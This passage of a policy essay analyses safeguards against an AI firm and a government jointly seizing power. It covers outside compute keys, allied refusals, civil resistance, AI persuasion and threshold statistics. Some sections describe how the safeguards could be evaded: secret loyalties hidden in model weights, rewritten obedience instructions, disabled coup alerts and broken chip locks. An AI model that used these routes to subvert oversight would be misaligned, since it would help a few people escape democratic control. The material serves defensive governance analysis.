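Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

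This fading would not protect a key that people must use within 48 hours, since the partners would need to persuade the public for only two days. An assembly chosen by lot would also be vulnerable to persuasion. In the experiments, 48 percent of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. If AI won over about 21 percent of the partners' opponents, public support would rise from 30 to 45 percent, and the chance that a majority of 100 random members supported the partners would rise from one in 100,000 to about 13 percent.

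People would probably be harder to persuade about a coup than about a policy proposal. The study's participants were paid volunteers, and nobody argued the other side. Someone who suspected the government of seizing power might refuse to talk to its chatbot. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply AI could sway a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In a joint seizure of power, one of those companies would be a partner, and people might already be using its chatbot to check whether the warnings were true.

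### Shareholders against a pact

Bostrom argues that his model makes extreme concentrations of power less likely because the company and the host government would each have a kind of veto, while a government-run project would have only one. This is a reasonable argument against nationalizing a firm whose leaders would resist a president, but neither veto would stop a seizure of power that both sides had agreed to. Bostrom also thinks that if AI advances very quickly, effective oversight may require an "unusually close coupling between the company and the government." Close oversight might catch a reckless firm, but it would also give the two sets of leaders more opportunities to collude.

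He expects investors, especially rich and politically influential ones, to defend the company against seizure by the state. Owners have done this before. When President Truman took over the US steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in less than two months. In a joint seizure of power, the company's leaders would not sue, so shareholders would have to discover the pact and take both partners to court themselves.

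Many shareholders might prefer not to block a joint seizure of power. The firm and the government would have no need to confiscate their shares, which might become very valuable if the company was about to share control of a superpower. Bostrom's model gives owners a strong reason to protect their property, but not necessarily other people's right to vote.

If shareholders did resist, the government could strip them of their votes by nationalizing the company with its chief executive's support. Bostrom proposes making nationalization difficult through laws, treaties, and overseas holding companies and data centers. Short of nationalization, the president could use emergency sanctions powers to freeze foreigners' assets, and Bostrom notes that existing rules on foreign investment can restrict foreign investors' votes.

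Even without such orders, shareholders act slowly and indirectly. Under Delaware law, which governs most large US companies, a shareholder meeting needs at least ten days' notice. The shareholders would then have to elect directors willing to dismiss the chief executive. If the founders held 91 percent of the votes, as in the example above, they would decide the outcome.

Bostrom's technical defense relies on governments rather than shareholders. A group of countries would each send regular signed messages that work like expiring licenses for the US data centers, and he suggests that two-thirds of the countries together could stop the data centers by withholding their messages. With nine countries, six would have to refuse, so the partners would need messages from only four. This would reassure a host worried about foreign interference, but the partners could meet this requirement much more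 easily than the one in Forethought's plan, in which six of nine governments must consent.

### Refusal to work or obey

Soldiers, officials and workers can also withhold the public's consent by refusing to cooperate. This older method needs no register or cryptography. A ruler needs their cooperation every day, so it resembles a short-term license that they can decline to renew.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan argued in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones because they attract more people from more parts of society. Some of those people have ties to the soldiers, officials and business leaders the regime depends on, whose defection can bring it down. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) counts 628 campaigns from 1900 to 2019 that tried to remove a national leader or win territorial independence. Among the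 565 that had ended, 51 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

The recent record is worse. Since 2010, fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded, though only 8 percent of violent ones have. According to the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* page, mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90 percent of cases since 2010. The 34 and 90 percent figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different kinds of movements.

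Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements explain the decline better than changes in the regimes. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3 percent since 2010. Organizers also rely more on social media, which makes crowds easy to gather and their members easy for the police to identify. More than half of recent movements have had a violent fringe, which gives governments an excuse for repression.

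High participation does not guarantee that a movement will succeed. Activists often cite a rule that no government can withstand the active opposition of 3.5 percent of its people, but Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describes this as a tendency rather than a law. A movement in Bahrain failed although more than 6 percent of the population took part, and most successful movements never reached 3.5 percent.

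Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports Chenoweth's finding that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do. In February 2020, for example, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China during the coronavirus outbreak. The government closed all but three checkpoints.

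Such strikes have force because the government cannot easily replace the strikers. Davidson and colleagues warn that after a coup, AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put any pressure on the government. The law might not stop employers from automating strikers' jobs. OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation* explains that US employers may permanently replace workers in an economic strike, such as one over pay, with other people. It is unclear whether they may permanently replace strikers with machines.

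The argument about AI labor is a forecast, since all the evidence on civil resistance comes from societies that depended on human labor. It seems right about office work and probably about surveillance, but some workers would keep their leverage for longer. The AI that replaced the strikers would run in data centers, which depend on technicians, electricians and power-plant crews. These workers could stop the AI by walking out, even if the chips had no locks. They would lose that leverage once robots could do the repairs.

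### Decisions that can wait

The public's key is most useful when changes require a public vote, because silence, delay and confusion then hinder the firm and the government. A constitution could require a referendum before anyone removed a foreign government or the opposition from the list of keyholders, or before a president took sole command of AI-controlled forces. The firm and the government would have to ask for these changes openly and win the vote, while the existing keyholders kept their power to refuse.

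Because AI's persuasive effect fades, there is reason to hold two votes on such changes, perhaps ten months apart. Two votes might not be enough, because the partners could campaign again before the second vote, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last. The count could also be rigged, so the other keyholders should refuse to change the chips' rules until observers not chosen by the host have confirmed both results.

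The public could also control how long the keyholders serve. A keyholder's term might end after two years unless a new assembly chosen by lot renewed it, and the assembly could dismiss a keyholder who had approved requests without examining them. This process would be too slow to stop an operation already under way, but it would limit how long a captured keyholder could keep approving requests. A colluding firm and government might try to use the same process to remove an honest keyholder. If the threshold rule counts an empty seat as a refusal, they would gain nothing from the dismissal until they had also chosen her successor, so a second assembly should make that choice.

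## What outside keys cost in sovereignty and security

A foreign government or international office that can stop a joint seizure of power can also stop an honest government from defending its country. The host country would therefore give up some sovereignty and security all the time, even when nobody was plotting a seizure. How much it would give up depends heavily on what the keys cover and how many outsiders have to agree.

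### Can an elected government give a key away?

The constitutional objection is that voters elect a government to run the country's defense and economy, and that government has no right to hand part of the job to people the voters can't remove. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) applied similar reasoning to the European Union's Lisbon Treaty. It held that integration may not leave member states without "sufficient political latitude" over matters such as the economy. According to the commentary *Lisbon Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, the court also named core state functions, including the use of military force, that Germany cannot transfer to the EU or can transfer only under restrictive conditions. Germany would be a founder of Forethought's proposed AGI project, so its court might have to decide whether other countries may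 switch off data centers on German soil.

American presidents claim wide freedom in military matters. The Congressional Research Service's *President's Constitutional Authority with Regard to the Armed Forces* (2025) reports that in 1993 President Clinton claimed authority to order US forces into NATO operations in Bosnia and protested when Congress tried to restrict him. In a statement on the Senate's annual defense bill, the White House (2025) objected that several provisions infringed on the president's role as commander in chief. An administration that objects to limits set by Congress would object much more if a foreign government, such as Canada's or Japan's, set them.

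One reply is that countries often limit their own defenses by treaty. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites under a 1987 agreement. But a government can break a treaty in an emergency and face the consequences later, whereas a lock on its chips takes away that choice. An exit clause would restore some of that choice. The United States used one to leave the 1987 treaty in 2019, after giving six months' notice. A president and a firm seizing power could also use an exit clause, but they would have to announce it and then wait.

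With outside keys, the United States would lack full control of its AI compute, as most other countries already do, but it would have more say over the terms. Much of the world runs AI on chips that American companies design and can update. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) notes that remote authentication, software updates and custody of encryption keys can all affect a country's autonomy, even when the hardware is local.

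A government also has to get its legislature's open approval for an outside key, so that later politicians can't dismiss the key as one leader's private bargain. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Congress did not learn until 1947 that Roosevelt had promised Britain a veto over the atomic bomb, and the veto was gone by January 1948. By contrast, the German Federal Constitutional Court (2009) announced that Germany could not finish ratifying the Lisbon Treaty until a law protecting parliament's right to participate had taken effect.

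### Refusal in wartime

A country under attack may have no time to ask for consent. In the Prize Cases of 1863, the US Supreme Court upheld a blockade that Abraham Lincoln had ordered without approval from Congress. The court said that a president facing invasion must respond "without waiting for any special legislative authority," a passage The Cipher Brief quotes. It would be strange to require a president to wait for a foreign government's consent when he need not wait for Congress.

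The 2026 war with Iran shows how allied consent works under pressure. The United States needed its allies' permission to use bases and airspace, much as it would need their permission to use AI compute if they held the keys. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, Spain refused to let American forces use two jointly operated bases for the strikes, and nearly 15 American aircraft left them, according to Geo News' *US jets leave Spanish bases after Madrid refuses their use* (2026). Britain first refused and then allowed the use of its bases for collective self-defense.

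By the end of March, Spain had also closed its airspace to planes involved in the strikes. Fox News' *More key US allies block military flights as Iran war rift widens* reports that France, by President Trump's account, had refused to let planes carrying military supplies to Israel fly over its territory. Italy refused to let US aircraft bound for the Middle East land at a base in Sicily. It received the flight plan when the planes were already in the air, and nobody had formally asked for permission, according to TRT World's *After Spain, US gets another 'no' as Italy denies American aircraft permission*. *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover* (Kington, 2026) adds that this use of the base fell outside existing agreements and needed parliamentary approval. A keyholder's own procedures could therefore delay its response to a request even if its leaders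 wanted to help.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the strongest case against such refusals in June, when he told NATO ministers that allies had put American troops "at risk" by denying them predictable access to bases (South China Morning Post, *Hegseth blasts Nato for not giving US access to European bases*, 2026). He also announced a six-month review of US forces in Europe.

The refusals apparently did little to hinder the campaign. Rzeczpospolita's *Amerykanie chcieli użyć bazy sojusznika z NATO. Nie otrzymali zgody* cites a White House official who said that the United States needed no support from Spain or anyone else and was meeting or exceeding its goals. An administration has reason to say this even if it is untrue, but the United States had other bases and routes. If foreign governments held keys to every frontier cluster, the United States would have no alternative, so similar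 refusals would do it much more harm. They would stop only the work done in data centers. Ships, planes, soldiers and drones that run AI on their own chips could keep fighting, but a military that relied on large models for planning and cyber defense would be badly weakened.

### Leaks, targets and lost time

With more keyholders, secrets can leak from more places. Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb's design. Donald Maclean, a British secretary of the committee that oversaw atomic cooperation, was also a Soviet spy. After the war, American officials worried about sharing reactor designs with a country "as exposed as the United Kingdom would be" in another war, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

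Americans also spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, so keeping foreigners out would not have kept the secret. Someone who holds a key to compute needs to know much less than Fuchs did, because a share of a signing key reveals nothing about how a model works. The main danger is that keyholders might leak the information they need to judge requests, but telling them less would make them easier to mislead. The locks would also provide some security. Petrie argues that built-in off-switches would protect against the theft and diversion of chips.

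Keyholders could also become targets. Iran responded to the 2026 attack with strikes on Israel, Jordan, Iraq and Gulf countries that hosted American military assets, TRT World reports. An enemy that could not reach a data center in Virginia might attack the foreign office that signs its licenses. If two offices must both sign, disabling either one would block the license. Spare holders and longer licenses would make such an attack less worthwhile, but longer licenses would also help anyone trying to seize power.

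Finally, the host might lose ground to rivals that have no such limits. Forethought concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one and could fall behind. If a developer had to wait two weeks for outside approval four times a year, it would lose eight weeks, roughly the lead that the fictional OpenBrain has over its Chinese competitor in *AI 2027*. Forethought replies that countries might gain a larger lead by pooling their resources. This is a fair point about a joint project, but a country that merely gives others a veto gains no pooled resources. Such a country could limit the delay by requiring consent only for running models at scale and for a few dangerous changes, not for ordinary research.

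### When outsiders dislike a lawful government

Outside holders might also use their keys against a government they dislike. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a chain of military authority that runs from American voters through the president they elect to the troops. A foreign holder is not part of that chain. Suppose voters elect a president who promised mass deportations, and he uses AI to carry them out lawfully. A foreign cabinet that found the policy repugnant could refuse to renew the licenses until he dropped it, and American voters could not remove that cabinet.

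The base refusals suggest that this worry is realistic, since those governments objected to the war or to the way Washington had asked, and none was trying to stop a coup. Ideology probably doesn't fully explain the refusals. John Hemmings of the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, told Fox News that one could attribute Spain's refusal to a socialist prime minister's dislike of Trump's movement, but Italy's right-leaning government also refused.

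The best reply is that a joint seizure of power breaks the first link in the chain, because the people can no longer remove the president. A foreign keyholder who acted only in that case would be protecting American voters, but it would be hard to limit the keyholder to that case. A treaty could require any holder that withholds its key to show evidence that the host's leaders are trying to escape lawful removal, and a panel could overrule the holder within a few days. But chips can't check why a key was withheld, so a holder acting in bad faith could still stop the machines until the panel decided.

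Fear of retaliation would discourage both frivolous and justified refusals. Trump threatened to cut off trade with Spain, according to Rzeczpospolita. But a refusal need not ruin the relationship. *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) reports that by August the United States was expanding its capacity for B-52 bombers at Morón, one of the two Spanish bases it had been unable to use against Iran.

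### How often two holders would wrongly refuse

Honest requests fail more often when more foreign holders must consent. Suppose two foreign holders each wrongly refuse 5 percent of honest requests, independently of each other. If either one's consent is enough, an honest request fails only when both refuse, which happens 0.25 percent of the time (0.05²). If both must consent, it fails when at least one refuses, which happens 9.75 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²).

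With weekly licenses, the second rule would wrongly stop the machines about five times a year (52 × 0.0975), and the first rule about once every eight years.

The table compares these failures with the protection against a joint seizure of power. As in the earlier example, each outside holder has a 10 percent chance of approving an illegitimate request.

| Outside consent needed | Honest request fails | Joint grab gets outside consent |
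|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 19% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 1% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |

For a given set of holders, changing the threshold can't both block more dishonest requests and approve more honest ones. Any group of signatures that meets a higher threshold also meets a lower one, so raising the threshold can only make approval harder, for honest and dishonest requests alike. More suspicious holders would also refuse more requests of both kinds.

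More holders, however, can improve both. A 3-of-5 rule does better on each than either two-holder rule, because the majority outvotes individual mistakes. Outside keys therefore seem to sacrifice little sovereignty or security, but this depends on the holders making their mistakes independently.

### Allies refuse together

The Iran war is evidence that allied keyholders would not decide independently of one another. Spain, France and Italy all restricted American flights, and at least two had similar reasons. Spain insisted on respect for the UN Charter, and Italy's prime minister, usually an ally of Trump, said the war went beyond international law. If five allies had held keys, three might well have refused at once.

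Suppose that in 2.5 percent of cases a shared event, such as an unpopular war, leads every holder to refuse an honest request. In another 5 percent, a shared event such as pressure from Washington leads them all to approve an illegitimate one. Their other mistakes are independent, and each holder's overall error rates are still 5 and 10 percent.

| Outside consent needed | Honest request fails | Joint grab gets outside consent |
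|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 2.6% | 14.7% |
| Both of two | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 2.5% | 5.1% |

Under the 3-of-5 rule, honest requests now fail about twenty times as often as before, and the holders consent to a joint seizure of power about six times as often. Adding more allies would barely help, because neither rate can fall below the probability of the shared event. Adding holders with different interests would help more, although a government that differs sharply from the host may also refuse more often.

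Wrongful refusals would also probably cluster in wars and other emergencies, when they would harm the host most. An average rate of 2.5 percent could mean no wrongful refusals for years and then several in a row during one month of an emergency.

### Keys that cover less

The host would give up less sovereignty and security if outsiders could stop its machines but didn't have to approve starting them. The machines would run unless a keyholder objected, so an absent or undecided official would never hold them up. Since the firm and its government could block a stop message, each keyholder would keep a server in its own country that signed every license renewal automatically unless an official intervened. The firm and its government could still do anything the foreign officials failed to notice.

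Another way is to limit the veto to a short list of acts, such as changing whom the AI obeys, releasing a model's weights and moving compute to military control. Forethought's plan has a similar list, and most decisions in it need only a simple majority. If the holders received four such requests a year instead of 52 renewals, a rule that two independent holders must both approve would wrongly block about one request every two and a half years, compared with five a year. In a war, the host could keep running everything it already had.

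The list would be hard to enforce. Davidson and colleagues recommend taking a digital fingerprint of each model after training and storing it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the model's weights, and in practice any change to the weights changes it. An outside holder could refuse to license a model whose fingerprint didn't match the approved one. But checking the fingerprint wouldn't detect a secret loyalty that was already in the model when the holder approved it. The partners could also leave the weights alone and change the written instructions on whose orders the model should follow, so the veto would have to cover those instructions. And they could avoid a formal transfer to the military by running the model for the police, or for hacking, on the firm's own clusters.

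### Notice, witnesses and emergencies

Outsiders could have a right to delay an act but not to forbid it. If the limit were 30 days, a hostile government that held a key could not block a lawful policy for more than 30 days. A joint seizure of power could still go ahead afterwards, but the opposition, the courts and the public would have a month's warning. Judging by the response to martial law in South Korea, 30 days might be long enough for a legislature to act but too short for a court. In a war, however, a 30-day delay could be as bad as a refusal.

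A treaty could also let foreign holders delay or refuse only if the host's leaders did something it named in advance, such as postponing an election, arresting legislators or defying the highest court. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention stock exchanges, which similarly stop trading when prices cross a level set in calm times. Limiting the foreign holders' power this way would remove most of the loss of sovereignty and security in ordinary times. But the partners would avoid these acts until they had deployed the loyal AI, so the rule would protect against the seizure itself much better than against the preparations for it.

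A foreign witness, such as an inspector at one of the largest clusters, could report unusual training runs or transfers but would have no power over the machines. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising ways to verify what AI developers do. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as requiring the ability to prevent or interrupt an action, so they would not count reporting as control. The firm and its government could also expel the witness, though doing so would itself warn others.

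She would be much more useful to a domestic keyholder, such as an opposition leader or a state governor, who would otherwise know little about what happened inside a data center. Foreigners would then supply evidence while Americans made the decision, which answers most of the constitutional objection. This seems to sacrifice the least sovereignty and security of any form of outside help, but it would fail once the colluding firm and government had automated police who could arrest the domestic keyholders.

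To deal with wars, the host could have a right of emergency release, which would let it run the machines without consent and justify this afterward. American surveillance law similarly lets the attorney general approve an urgent wiretap at once but requires an application to the surveillance court within seven days. The danger is that people seizing power would declare an emergency. President Yoon's attempt in South Korea was over in about six hours, so a week without outside consent could be enough.

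Hardware could at least limit the size of the release. Petrie's chips count operations, so the holders could give the host a reserve worth seven days of computing in advance. After using it up, the host would need their consent for more. Any use of the reserve could also immediately alert every keyholder and the opposition. The partners would still have seven days of computing, plus whatever remained on the ordinary license, and could perhaps use that time to break the locks.

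A country would need to practice using whichever design it chose. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact." A yearly drill on a few clusters would show whether the keys worked, and the host's generals would also learn from it how much a refusal would hurt.

### Expiry dates and reciprocal keys

An expiry date makes an outside key easier to accept, because a bad choice of holders is not permanent. Forethought's draft treaty is interim, and its members would agree on a lasting one within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever came first. That timing is risky, because the host might by then have overwhelming power and little reason to renew anyone's veto. Partners who planned to seize power could wait until then. It would be safer to let each holder's term expire but keep the existing rules in force until the members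 agreed on new ones.

Under a reciprocal agreement, the host country would hold keys to other countries' compute, and they would hold keys to its compute. Its leaders could then present the agreement at home as a trade. The trade would be unequal for the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Reciprocity could also backfire in a joint seizure of power. A president who held a key to Japan's data centers could threaten to shut them down unless Japan signed his renewals. Countries that wanted to resist him would therefore need to be able to suspend his key without his consent.

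### Protection without outside keys

A country could avoid all of these costs by relying on domestic measures. Davidson and colleagues recommend several, and these work well as long as either the firm or the executive is honest.

If a country has several independent AI developers, no single firm can offer a president exclusive access to the best models, and each firm's AI can check the others'. Rivals with similar models could probably expose or resist a pact if they kept their compute. But a president needs only one willing partner, and more firms mean more chances to find one. If each of five chief executives independently had a 5 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of at least one agreeing would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The president could then direct the other firms' compute to that partner. Davidson and colleagues also warn that several military suppliers could all use AI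 from the same developer and so provide little independent protection.

Developers in other countries would be harder for the president to reach. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could build frontier models and must do so to protect their sovereignty. These countries would then have their own source of AI without having to ask Washington for anything. That might stop American plotters from dominating the world, but it would do little to protect people inside the United States.

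Wide access to capable AI would help legislators, journalists and opposition parties understand what a government was doing and plan a response. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing strategic capabilities with all political parties, and even foreign governments, if public release would be too dangerous. They also suggest configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. These measures would make it harder to prepare a coup in secret. But a firm colluding with the government could keep its best model private and turn off the alerts, and the government could classify the project so that few people could find out.

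Legal limits on military AI would address its most dangerous use. Davidson and colleagues tentatively propose that autonomous weapons never fire on their own country's citizens, so that only human soldiers could be used against an uprising. They would also divide control of the weapons among many officers. If these rules were already built into the weapons and many independent teams had tested them, a later president would have to change the weapons before using them for a coup. But the firm that maintains the software could make that change for him. The limits would therefore protect best against a pact made after the weapons entered service, provided that the government and the firm could not alter them, either separately or together.

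For that last condition, an outside key could be worth the loss of sovereignty and security. A country could rely on domestic measures for ordinary oversight and give outsiders a veto only over changes to those measures. The outsiders would have no part in daily military decisions, but a president and a chief executive could not remove the measures by themselves.

### Who would agree to such keys, and when

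The United States has no obvious reason to accept outside keys now, and resistance extends well beyond the current administration. Lawfare reports that groups such as the Center for a New American Security and the Business Roundtable have urged the country to build critical AI infrastructure at home and avoid depending on foreign states.

The atomic bomb produced the same reaction. *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation* (Jones, 2011) describes how British governments between 1950 and 1954 sought a formal promise that the United States would consult them before using the bomb, while the Americans, under presidents from both parties, were determined to decide alone. A position paper for Truman's 1950 talks recommended making no commitment that restricted American action.

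Davidson and colleagues offer a reason for leaders to accept limits anyway. Behind a "veil of ignorance," a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. A leader who didn't know who would control the most powerful AI would have good reason to prevent anyone from using it to seize power, since the winner might be an enemy. The argument is weaker for a president or the head of a leading AI firm, because they already know they are in a strong position.

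Delay can restore some of that uncertainty. Older chips without locks would remain useful into the 2030s, so a law passed now would mostly bind future presidents. Congress similarly exempted Truman, the sitting president, when it proposed the two-term limit in 1947. A president might accept keys that would constrain only his successors, especially if he feared that the other party would win. Firms have a similar reason to accept them, since each might worry that a future president will partner with a rival.

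Waiting for clearer evidence of danger could make American leaders more or less willing to accept outside keys. Forethought thinks that they would make much larger sacrifices if they believed AI was about to improve explosively, and that other countries' threats would then be more credible. But the same belief would make sole control look more valuable, and by then the leaders might know who would have it. Forethought wants detailed plans ready in case political opinion changes suddenly. A public scandal or accident could cause such a change before any one firm or government had a decisive lead.

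Smaller steps could begin sooner. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older control mechanisms and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. They propose starting with publication, then contracts, then law. An AI firm could begin by naming the people who can stop its largest clusters and publishing the results of a test. A contract could later give an outsider the authority to stop them, if the government allowed it. Only a law or treaty could keep that authority in place if the firm and the government both wanted to remove it.

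Foreign governments would also have to be willing to hold the keys. A government that refused a request could face tariffs or lose American troops, and one that approved it could share the blame for a coup. Some might prefer to spend the money on their own AI. The countries most likely to accept are those that already expect to suffer if a few people take power in the United States. They would have more bargaining power if they agreed on their terms before approaching Washington.
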